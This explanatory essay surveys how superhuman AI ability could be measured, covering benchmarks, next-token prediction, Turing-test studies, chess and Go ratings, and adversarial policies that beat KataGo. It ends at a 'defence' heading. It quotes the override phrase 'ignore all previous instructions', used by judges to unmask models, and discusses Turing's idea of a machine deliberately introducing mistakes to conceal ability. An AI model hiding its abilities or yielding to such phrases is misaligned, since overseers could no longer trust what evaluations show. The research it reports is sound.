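# What a test of superhuman AI ability would need to measure

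## What "superhuman" can mean for a language model

An AI system is superhuman at a task when it does the task better than humans do. Chess engines have clearly been superhuman for decades. Researchers, companies and journalists now use the same word for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The word is much harder to define for these models because they can attempt almost any task that people do with text, and because "humans" may mean a random adult, a trained specialist or the best specialist alive.

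A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, mostly from the internet. At each point in that writing, the program assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. To write, the model picks a token from its own predictions, adds it to the text and starts again. Developers usually train the model further so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing them, and they add software that lets it run programs, search the web and work through a task over many steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software a harness.

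People who call such a system capable may mean one of three things. The first is performance on set tasks, which is the easiest to measure because the answers are known and the system can be scored against them. The second is open-ended discovery, which means finding something correct and valuable that nobody knew before, such as a theorem or a drug, so no answer key exists when the work begins. The third is general competence, the ability to do a wide range of tasks and learn new ones, which proposals for "levels" of artificial general intelligence try to grade. A system can have one of these abilities without the others. A model could pass every medical examination without ever suggesting a treatment that doctors had not already tried, and a program that proves new theorems may be useless for anything else.

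Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that researchers mostly report results on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) as if the result were the capability. For example, they treat a good score on some mathematics problems as the ability to do mathematics. People need the ability itself from a system that will file their taxes or teach their children.

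### Five choices behind the claim

Checking a claim of superhuman ability requires knowing which humans the model is said to outperform, on which tasks, under what conditions, by what margin, and how reliably.

A post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *superhuman isn't well specified*, illustrates the choice of humans, the reference group, with a case from radiology. CheXNet is a 2017 model that detects pneumonia. Its developers compared it with four radiologists, and it beat three of them. Fewer than 1% of people are radiologists, so the model was better than 99% of humans, and better than about 75% of the people whose job it is. Would it count as superhuman if it beat every radiologist but one? What if that one had died or retired? The post treats this as an axis of strength, running from better than the average person, through better than the average expert and better than all but the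 very best, to better than everyone. (The 75% rests on four people, so even the position on the axis is rough.)

The post's other axis is effort, which belongs with the test conditions of time, tools and cost. Its example is OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual logic puzzles. The average online worker scored about 64%. But o3 attempted each puzzle 1,024 times, at a cost of about $3,000 per puzzle, while a person can solve one for about $5. Whether o3 was superhuman at these puzzles therefore depends on whether cost counts.

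The range of tasks matters most when a single word covers many skills. Persuasion might mean changing a loosely held opinion or a firm one, with or without knowing the listener's history, and with or without getting the listener to act. A system could be superhuman at persuading people to donate $5 but very bad at persuading them to join a monastery. The same problem arises even in games. The post originally listed the video game Dota 2 among the superhuman cases, but its author removed it after a reader pointed out that OpenAI's system had beaten a top professional team only in matches limited to some of the game's characters.

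A system's margin over humans means little unless it is larger than chance would produce. On a test of 100 questions, a system that gets 90 right has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so its lead over a human average of 88 could easily be due to chance. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

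An average success rate also doesn't show how reliable a system is. Suppose two systems each succeed in half of their attempts, but the first solves the same half of the tasks every time, while the second has an even chance on every task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes such systems by reporting both the average success rate and the share of tasks on which every repeated run succeeds. Over ten runs, that share is 50% for the first system and about 0.1% for the second. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a related score, (2p − 1)², where p is a system's success rate on one task. The score is 1 when the system always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. The paper combines this score with measures of robustness to disturbances and of how well a system's stated confidence matches its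 results. Across 15 models released over 24 months, accuracy had risen much faster than reliability.

### Next-word prediction: a superhuman result from 2022

Language models surpassed humans at next-token prediction, the task they were trained on, before they were very useful. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) made the comparison with models that are now obsolete, but the experiment is still a good example because it makes most of the five choices explicit.

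Researchers built a website that showed players a passage of ordinary web text and asked them to guess the single most likely next token. The site then revealed the right token, and the player guessed the one after it. The sixty players were staff or advisers of the researchers' laboratory, or members of a Facebook group, paid $30 an hour. They made 18,530 guesses in total and were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3, then a leading model, got 56% on the same data. GPT-Neo-125M, a model more than a thousand times smaller, beat every player. Practice did not help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each were right between 26% and 32% of the time.

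Training rewards a language model for all the probabilities it assigns, not only for picking the most likely token. The usual measure of these probabilities is perplexity, which is 2 to the power L, where L is the average number of bits of surprise at the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely options. No human can write down probabilities for some 50,000 tokens, so Shlegeris and colleagues showed 54 people two candidates at a time, one from the original text and one from the language model GPT-2 small, and asked how likely each was. They used the ratios between many such answers to estimate the probability people would have given to the right token. Humans again did worse than GPT-2 small, but this second result is less reliable because some participants found the scoring confusing, and people who are bad at stating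 probabilities will look bad at predicting text.

This clear win impressed few people, partly because nobody is employed to guess the next token. More importantly, predicting text and writing it well are different skills, and people in 2022 still wrote more coherent prose than GPT-2. A predictor has to weigh all the plausible continuations, while a writer needs only one reasonable one. Prediction also rewards picking up quirks of spelling, format and subject that no reader would care about. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have won by storing more general knowledge than any person, and that a good predictor may still plan badly. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a later experiment that supports this. Models trained on taxi rides in Manhattan predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but the street map that researchers reconstructed from their predictions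 was full of impossible streets, and the models failed when the route included an unusual detour.

### Does human text set a cap?

One might expect a model that learns by imitating human writing to end up about as good as the writers. Silver and Sutton (2025) defend a careful version of this view in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, arguing that imitation alone "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important topics. New theorems and technologies lie outside existing human data. An imitator also inherits the mistakes of its time. A system trained on the thought of 300 years ago might have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, and only experiments could have taken it further.

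In the best-known reply, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting text is harder than producing it. For example, a web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The person who made the list only had to multiply, but a model that sees the product first has to factorise it to predict what follows, which is extremely hard for large numbers. Similarly, a scientist reports the result of an experiment after running it, whereas a model gains from predicting the result in advance. Training therefore keeps rewarding improvement after the model has matched the people who wrote the text.

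Several readers accepted that conclusion but objected to part of the reasoning. Yudkowsky also calls the training task harder than being a human, and they answered that being a human has no upper limit either, since a cleverer person would do better at it. They added that the best possible score on a task is a poor guide to the score a particular model will reach. Yudkowsky grants that GPT models will not factorise large numbers, whatever the reward. His argument therefore removes one reason to expect a cap at human level, but it doesn't show whether any given model will exceed that level.

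Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested whether a model can play chess better than the players it learns from. They trained models on records of online games, keeping only players below a chosen rating. Models trained only on players rated up to 1000, or up to 1300, played at about 1500. A model that copies its data perfectly has an expected result equal to the average of the players' results, which cannot exceed the best player's. Choosing the most common move can do better because it works like a vote. If each player finds the best move 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% over various bad moves, a model that always plays the most common move plays the best one every time. The gain depends on players making different mistakes, and it has limits, since a model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play above 1500.

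*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can outperform the experts it learns from, one of which is voting. In the paper's simulations, a model that learned from 100 experts, each correct on only a fifth of the facts, answered over 80% of questions correctly. A model can also learn to rely on whichever expert knows the subject, or combine facts from different experts to answer a question none of them could have answered alone.

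A model can therefore outdo every individual it learned from, so the simple form of the cap is false. Silver and Sutton's narrower point still holds, because pooling what people know may never produce a result that no combination of existing knowledge contains. They propose learning from experience instead. For example, AlphaProof, a mathematics system, started from about 100,000 formal proofs by humans and then generated 100 million more by trial and error, using a program that checks proofs. Developers now train language models on much besides human text, so the question of what a pure text predictor could achieve has become academic, as one of Yudkowsky's readers remarked.

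### From a score to an ability

A verifier is whatever determines whether an answer is right. AlphaProof uses a proof-checking program, but a verifier can also be an answer key, a human judge, the result of a game or a later event. The choice matters for superhuman claims because a weak verifier can give a strong system too low a score. Silver and Sutton make this point about human raters, who cannot reward a strategy if they don't see its merit.

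Every test has a ceiling, the highest result it can record. If experts score 95% on an examination, a system can beat them by at most five points, and some of those points may reflect errors in the answer key. A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems' scores bunch together near the ceiling. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, require the top models' scores to be statistically indistinguishable and close to the best observed. By their index, 29 of 60 text benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. That count depends on how much weight the index gives to test size. Under a different weighting, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. Models can pass the human score without saturating a benchmark, because their scores may still differ measurably from one another.

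A test can leave room for higher scores and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity, a term from psychology, is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues break this into parts, using the GSM8K benchmark as an example. The ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the score is the number of answers that exactly match the key. Problems can arise at each step. For instance, exams that forbid calculators use convenient numbers, so a good result on them does not predict how a model will handle awkward ones. Of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed, 53% came with some evidence of validity and 32% with a human baseline, which is a human group's score on the same test.

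Even a valid test records one performance, which may differ from the underlying ability. Psychologists and linguists call this the difference between performance and competence. A child may fail a reasoning test because the wording confused her, and a model may fail because the test requires an answer format it handles badly. A test can also overstate ability. Van Duijn and colleagues report that GPT-4, a model from 2023, decoded a simple cipher in 51% of cases when the hidden sentence was a likely one and in 13% when it was unlikely, so a test made up of ordinary sentences would have overstated how well it could decode the cipher.

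Human scores can also mislead. The players in the next-token game had never studied how the models split words into fragments, and when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap between people and models shrank considerably.

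## Turing's imitation game

In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed comparing machines with people through typed conversation. In what is now called the Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine without seeing either, then decides which is the person. The test has no answer key or fixed list of questions. Every game includes a person, so the test always has a human baseline. But the best a machine can do is pass for that person, so the test can't show whether its abilities are superhuman.

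### The game Turing described

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) starts with the question "Can machines think?" but soon drops it, because answering it would require defining "machine" and "think". If the definitions had to follow ordinary usage, the answer would depend on an opinion poll, which he considered absurd. He wanted a related question that an experiment could settle.

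The game starts with a man and a woman sitting apart from an interrogator, who knows them as X and Y and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help, which Turing thought she could probably do best by telling the truth. Everyone types so that voices don't reveal the answer. Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing's new question is whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as when a man was playing. Later in the paper, he gives the woman's part to a man. Most researchers have since dropped the guessing about sex and ask judges to tell a person from a machine.

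Typing also separates intellectual abilities from physical ones. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The interrogator can still raise almost any subject. In Turing's sample exchange, the witness declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, finds a checkmate after 15 seconds and takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 to 70764. The witness answers 105621 instead of the correct 105721, and Turing does not comment on the error.

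Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers with a memory of about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) would play well enough that an average interrogator had no more than a 70% chance of identifying them after five minutes. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that these figures are part of his forecast and that the criterion is the comparison with a human player, although people often treat the figures as the pass mark. A machine that judges identify 70% of the time loses more than two games for each one it wins. Researchers now usually require that judges do no better than guessing.

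### The first models to pass

For decades no program came close to passing. The best-known early chatbot, ELIZA, dates from the 1960s and follows simple hand-written rules. Language models did better, at first in an easier version of the test in which the judge talks to a single witness and decides whether it is human. With two witnesses, the judge can compare the machine with a person and knows that exactly one of them is human. In earlier three-party experiments, judges identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

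Jones and Bergen reported the first passes in the three-party game in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). According to the final version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), they recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 online workers through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as judge and four as human witness. Judges saw the two conversations side by side and had five minutes to question both witnesses. They then said which witness they thought was human, how confident they were, and why. The 1,023 games had a median length of eight messages.

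The researchers gave some models only a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human, plus background information about the game and recent news. In other games they added a persona, telling the model to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Their software also delayed each reply in proportion to the length of the messages, much as Turing's witness paused before answering the addition problem.

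The win rate is the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human. Guessing would give 50%.

| Witness | Students | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
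| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A win rate near 50% is ambiguous because careless judges would produce it too, so the experiment included ELIZA as a check. Judges picked the real human over ELIZA in 77% of games, so most were paying attention. But GPT-4.5 without the persona did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Some judges chose ELIZA because they found it too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

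The persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73%, so whoever wrote the instructions may deserve part of the credit. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model. Still, Bergen accepts in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but are less able to work out how to do so.

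Few judges asked the kind of questions Turing had imagined. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50% (a game could fall into several categories). They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the writing style or the flow of the conversation. Verdicts based on a witness's ignorance were among the most accurate. One judge, for example, picked a witness as the human because the witness did not know something that "any AI should know".

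### Newer games

Jones and Bergen later repeated the experiment with 205 online workers and games of exactly 15 minutes. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56%, and ELIZA 17%.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran the test in Finnish in May 2026. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because language models train on much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs considerably from the formal written language. Judges sent each question to both the model and another participant, and saw the two answers at once. The model had written its own instructions from the game description that the human players received, and the software was set to make it match the length of the human's answer.

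Of the 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly in their final verdict, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen summarise this with an identification ratio, which is correct verdicts minus incorrect ones, divided by all verdicts. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means chance. The ratio was 0.03, so the model passed by the standard they had set in advance. But with so few judges, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36, so the experiment could have missed a moderate ability to spot the model. It also had no weak imitator like ELIZA to show that these judges could catch one.

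In November 2026 Wellyanto and colleagues published a harder version of the game, in which the machine imitates a particular person and the judge knows that person. Their system drew on ten years of one author's private messages, and 20 of the author's friends and colleagues were the judges. The judges picked the real author over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. When the system played against a friend who was also imitating the author, they picked the system in 7 of 10. Neither result differs significantly from chance. Unusually, the second comparison tests a machine against human imitators, so a larger version could show that a system is better than people at impersonation.

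### Why the score stops at the human level

Turing discusses the problem of excessive ability while answering the claim that machines cannot make mistakes. A critic might say that the interrogator could expose the machine by setting arithmetic problems, because its "deadly accuracy" would give it away. Turing answers that a machine programmed for the game would "deliberately introduce mistakes" to confuse the interrogator.

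Hiding superhuman ability helps a machine win the imitation game, but it limits what the game can measure. Suppose one machine adds about as well as an ordinary person, and a second can also factorise enormous numbers and recall every medical journal. If the second machine shows what it can do, the judge knows at once that it is not human, and it loses. To win, it has to answer as the first machine would, with the same delays and errors. The two then produce the same conversations and get the same score. Ability above the human level therefore either lowers the score or does not affect it, and playing more games will not distinguish the two machines.

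Turing conceded that the game might also reject a machine that thinks. A man who tried to pass as a machine would fail immediately because he is slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, but nobody would conclude that he cannot think. Likewise, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play the game well. He therefore treated passing as evidence of thinking, but failing proves little. People can also fail such tests for reasons other than a lack of intelligence. Sociologists have long used imitation games to study human groups, and Segersven and Henttonen mention earlier work in which second-generation Finnish Somalis, who had grown up in Finland, found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

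Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the real person. This result is superhuman in a narrow sense, because GPT-4.5 was better than students and online workers at convincing their peers, in five minutes of typing, that it was human. Jones and Bergen explain that judges can only compare a witness with their own ideas of how people and machines write, and a model can fit those ideas better than a real person does. This is a real ability and useful for fraud, but it is the only one in which the game can show a machine to be ahead. The human witnesses also had no coaching, and Jones and Bergen suggest that people told to play the same introverted 19-year-old as GPT-4.5 might have done as well.

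Writers disagree about what passing the test shows, even at the human level. Conffab's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), which reproduces a comment from the journal *Nature*, treats a pass as a sign that machines now have the flexible, general competence Turing had in mind. Bergen says the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, and that the models won by making mistakes as a human would. The judges' questions support Bergen's view, because they tested knowledge or reasoning in only one game in eight, so the models did not have to show much general competence. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues, 2022) gives more direct evidence. It reports 72,191 Turing-like tests in language and vision, in which how well a system imitated people was almost unrelated to its scores on conventional measures of AI performance.

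### The examiner's part in a pass

Whether a machine passes also depends on who is judging. Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023), in *Pseudointelligence*, build a mathematical definition around this fact, borrowing from the theory of random numbers. In their example, a coin toss is random enough to be fair if the other player calls it by eye, but not if that player has sensors that measure the toss and a computer that can predict how the coin will land. They argue that apparent intelligence, like randomness, depends on the observer's resources.

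Their definition has an evaluator e, a model g and a capability μ. The capability is the real thing that the model is supposed to match, described by the answers it would give to each question and how often it would give them. The evaluator puts a series of questions to a hidden respondent, choosing each in the light of the earlier answers, and finally accepts or rejects the respondent as genuine. The evaluator cannot tell the model from the real thing when

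|Pr[e accepts g] − Pr[e accepts μ]| ≤ ε

The model passes if the evaluator's chance of accepting it differs from the chance of accepting the real thing by no more than a small tolerance, ε. Suppose an evaluator accepts the real thing 90% of the time and the model 88% of the time. The gap is 0.02, so with a tolerance of 0.05 the model passes. A sharper evaluator might accept the real thing 95% of the time and the same model only 40% of the time. The gap would then be 0.55, and the model would fail.

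Murty and colleagues use the word "pseudointelligent" only for systems that learn. One learning system studies examples of a capability and produces a model, while a second studies its own examples and produces an evaluator for that capability. The first system is pseudointelligent relative to the second if, for every capability in a stated class, its model passes with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small allowed probability of failure. Anyone who reports a pass should therefore also report the resources behind the evaluator, such as training examples, computing power and number of questions. If developers put more resources into models, evaluators also need more resources for a pass to mean as much as before.

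The formula also has a human ceiling, because it takes the absolute value of the gap and the best possible gap is zero. A model that the evaluator accepts more often than the real thing is as distinguishable as one that it accepts less often by the same amount. Applied loosely to the three-party game, the formula gives a gap of 46 percentage points between GPT-4.5's 73% and the humans' 27%. Anyone who knew about the judges' bias could reverse their verdicts and be right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that in this sense the model may have failed a test of indistinguishability.

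The definition does not require the real thing to be a person. If μ were perfect play in chess endgames, a gap of zero against a strong enough evaluator would mean perfect play, which is beyond any human. Turing's game has a ceiling at the human level because he chose a human as the standard.

### Would a stricter game help?

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Large language models pass the Turing test* argued, in response to Jones and Bergen's result, that nobody should announce a pass until a model succeeds under stricter conditions. The stricter conditions usually proposed are longer games, expert judges and hostile questions.

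Extra time has helped judges less than one might expect. In the five-minute study, judges did better against LLaMa in longer games, which suggested that more time would help them identify it. But LLaMa also won 56% of the 15-minute games, which contained nearly three times as many messages. Judges in the Finnish games did no better than chance, even though those games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Nobody in these studies talked to a model for many hours or over several days, when a person would be expected to remember what was said and to have done something in the meantime.

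The right kind of expertise looks more promising. Jones and Bergen's judges were no more accurate if they knew about language models or used chatbots often. The students did better than the online workers, perhaps because they could ask a fellow student about campus slang and places to eat, but GPT-4.5 still fooled most of them. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but was unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training. Similarly, Wellyanto and colleagues report on another group's experiment, in which current methods of imitating one volunteer's messages were far better at fooling strangers than the volunteer's acquaintances.

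The examiner could also be a machine, though the evidence on how well machines judge is mixed. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reports an experiment in which seven chatbots acted as judges and identified only three AI participants in 98 tests. But Zhang and colleagues found that even simple AI judges were better than human ones at telling people's answers from machines'.

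Jones and Bergen's most accurate judges used hostile questioning. They typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, a common trick for making a language model drop its role. Few judges tried this, so the tactic may have worked, or the people who thought of it may have been better judges. In Finland, judges who probed the known weaknesses of language models had an identification ratio of 0.29, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Those who went by style, often taking colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, had a ratio of −0.35, which is worse than chance.

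Turing also considered questions that a machine is certain to fail. Mathematicians had proved that for any computer there are yes-or-no questions, about the behaviour of certain other machines, that it must answer wrongly or not at all. Turing replied that nobody had proved that people are free of such limits. In the game, such a question would also be useless unless the human witness could answer it.

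All these changes would make the test harder to pass, but none would give a machine credit for being better than the human witness. A more expert witness would raise the level of ability the test can show. If a leading physicist were the witness and other physicists the judges, a model that passed would have shown that it can discuss physics like a leading physicist. But a model with a better theory than anyone's would still have to hide it to pass. Another option is a series of games, with a climber as the witness in one, a physicist in the next and a Finnish poet after that. No single person could pass in all of them, so a model that did would have a superhuman range, even though it had only matched the specialist in each subject.

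To credit a machine with superhuman ability, judges would have to compare the quality of the witnesses' work rather than guess which witness is human. Several later proposals do not require the machine to pose as a human. These include the Lovelace tests, which require original creations, and the Einstein Test, in which a model must rediscover a known scientific breakthrough.

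## Chess and Go: ranking by competition

A machine playing chess or Go only has to win, so it can use abilities no person has, which a machine in Turing's game would have to hide. Board games are the clearest case of superhuman ability because the rules are fixed and nobody disputes the result. The rules determine the winner, so no examiner has to understand why a move was good. Opponents exist at every strength and include other programs, so a program that has beaten every human can still be tested.

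In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. Go took longer, partly because, as Fortune (2016) noted, a player has far more moves to choose from. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. A later version beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in 2017. These matches showed that the machines could beat the best players, but they included too few games to give a good estimate of how much stronger the machines were.

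### Elo ratings

Chess players measure margins with the Elo system, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. It turns the results of many games into one number for each player. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If player A has the rating R_A and player B has R_B, A's expected score per game is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two players with equal ratings expect to score half a point each, while a player rated 200 points above the opponent expects to score 0.76. After each game, player A's rating changes by K × (S − E_A), where S is A's actual score, E_A is A's expected score, and K is a constant, set at 10 for top players. Players who do better than expected therefore gain rating points until the predictions fit their results.

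Suppose a player rated 2850 meets a chess engine rated 3600. The difference of 750, divided by 400, is 1.875, and 10 to that power is about 75. The player's expected score is therefore 1/(1 + 75), or about 0.013 points a game. Over 100 games that is 1.3 points, which might mean two or three draws and no wins. Each draw would raise the player's rating by almost 5 points, and each loss would lower it by only 0.13. No human currently has a rating of 2850. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists Magnus Carlsen first in December 2026 with 2804, and his record is 2882.

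The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 to everyone's rating would change none of its predictions. A rating is meaningful only relative to those of players connected by games, and humans and engines now play in largely separate pools. In the 1980s the Swedish testing group SSDF tried to keep engine ratings aligned with human ratings, and in 1985 it lowered all its engine ratings by 49 points. Pohl (2026), who tests engines on two notebook computers, no longer tries to compare the two. He rates the newest version of Stockfish, the leading engine, at 3905 and calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks engines can no longer be given realistic human ratings.

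The rating of the previous version, Stockfish 18, depends heavily on the choice of pool. Pohl rates it at 3875, while the Computer Chess Index (2026) gives it 3627 in games with about a minute per side. CCRL (2026), a list run by a team of testers, gives it 4103 at Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions. By the formula, a human rated 2850 would score one point in about 90 games against an engine rated 3627, but one in about 370 against an engine rated 3875. So although nobody doubts that the engine would win, the figure of 0.013 is a rough extrapolation.

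Go allows a more direct measure of the margin because the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo, a leading open-source program, taking a two-stone handicap. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), valued the two stones at about 17 points on the board. Shin lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points. He won the third by 11.5, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). He had five hours per game, whereas KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate while he was thinking. Three games are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that the gap under those conditions was about two stones.

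### Why engines need other engines

A human opponent is almost useless for comparing two engines that are both far stronger. The Stockfish team reports that version 19 gains up to 44 Elo points over version 18. With a 44-point gain, the newer version would score about 56% against the older one, and roughly a hundred games between them would usually be enough to tell this from an even match. A human rated 2850 would score about 1.1 points per hundred games against version 18 (taking its rating as 3627) and 0.9 against version 19. Distinguishing the two versions with the same confidence would take around 6,000 human games against each.

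Engine testers can easily play that many games. In Pohl's test, version 18 scored 45.8% against version 19 over 3,000 games, which puts it 30 points behind, with a margin of error of about 8. Stockfish gained 348 points on the Computer Chess Index between its November 2016 and January 2026 versions, all after engines had passed the best humans.

Competition has a ceiling too, though far above human level. Two perfect players would score equally however many games they played. Top engines already draw so often from balanced openings that their ratings bunch together, as a tester explains in the forum thread *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?* (Wolfgang and Banks, 2024). To separate them, Pohl starts games from positions that favour White. In 27,000 such games, White won 36%, Black won 0.1% and the rest were draws.

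### When the graders fall behind

In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim uses chess to argue that people may not notice when AI becomes far better than the best humans at other tasks. He imagines someone trying to evaluate chess programs in 1970, when the program Mac Hack VI could win some tournaments but was much weaker than a grandmaster. Grandmasters could have graded each move, and for decades their grades would have ranked the programs correctly. By the late 1990s, the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the ones that won. About ten years later, every leading program was better than the graders, so a low grade might mean either a blunder or a move the grader did not understand.

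A grandmaster who loses every game to an engine can't necessarily tell whether it is slightly or vastly stronger. Testers found out by making engines play each other. Manheim concludes from those games that chess programs did not pull far ahead of the best humans until about a decade after Deep Blue's victory.

AlphaGo's second game against Lee shows that experts can misjudge a strong move. On move 37, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Most professionals would not have considered the move, and some observers at first took it for a mistake. Michael Redmond, a professional player commentating on the game, called it "creative" and "unique", and Lee took unusually long to reply. AlphaGo won, and Lee said afterwards that he had never felt ahead.

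The win shows that AlphaGo played better over the whole game, but it does not prove that move 37 itself was good, because the game lasted 211 moves and at least one professional thought the advantage had changed hands several times. Graders could also go wrong by judging moves by the size of the lead, because AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by 1½ points over an 80% chance of winning by 20. Later in the same game, commentators called move 167 an obvious mistake because it seemed to give Lee a chance.

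Medicine usually has no contest that could show the graders were wrong. Suppose doctors find cancer on 50 of 1,000 scans, and their verdicts become the answer key. An AI system marks the same 50 scans and 10 more, on which the cancer is still too faint for any doctor to see. Those 10 count as false alarms, so the system scores worse than the doctors even though it found more cancers. Manheim points out that the patients might develop visible cancer a year later, which would prove the system right, but only if somebody went back to check.

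He thinks treatment is a harder case. If a system recommends a drug that doctors believe is harmful, they will refuse to prescribe it, and nobody will find out whether it would have worked. A randomised trial could settle the matter by comparing how patients fared, without anyone having to understand the recommendation. But doctors and ethics committees would first have to allow a treatment that looked wrong to them. Even a measurable outcome may not show the size of an advantage. Manheim's example is self-driving cars, which he considers superhumanly safe already. Because they obey the speed limit, accident figures don't show whether they could also drive safely at much higher speeds.

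Manheim's argument therefore applies to tasks that have neither a contest nor an outcome that someone will check. Some researchers try to create a contest by having language models question one another, but someone or something must still decide which answers are right.

### The attacks on KataGo

Go ratings can also miss a program's weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set out to beat KataGo without playing better Go. They trained a second program, the adversary, against a fixed copy of KataGo, and it learned only from its own moves. The researchers could query KataGo's neural network for its output in any position, but they could not inspect its internals. The adversary used those outputs to predict KataGo's replies when planning ahead. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to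 win.

The first adversary exploited a technicality by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, meaning without looking ahead. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

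They repeated the training against the corrected program and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) explains that such positions rarely occur in human games.

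The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human. More search reduced KataGo's losses, but at 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home equipment, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

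Yet the adversary was bad at Go. Tony Wang, a novice player on the research team, beat it convincingly in a game published in *Human games*. The adversary was planning for KataGo's replies rather than his, which may have made it easier to beat, but other amateurs beat it as well. The results are circular, since the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. No set of Elo ratings can represent this. By the formula, a 97.3% score against KataGo puts the adversary about 620 points above it, even though a novice can beat the adversary.

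People can also use the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a team member ranked one level below the top amateur grade according to Vice, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He won even after giving it a nine-stone handicap, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Shin, the best player in the world, needed two extra stones to beat KataGo with more orthodox play. Other people have used the strategy against several other leading Go programs.

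### Attempts at defence

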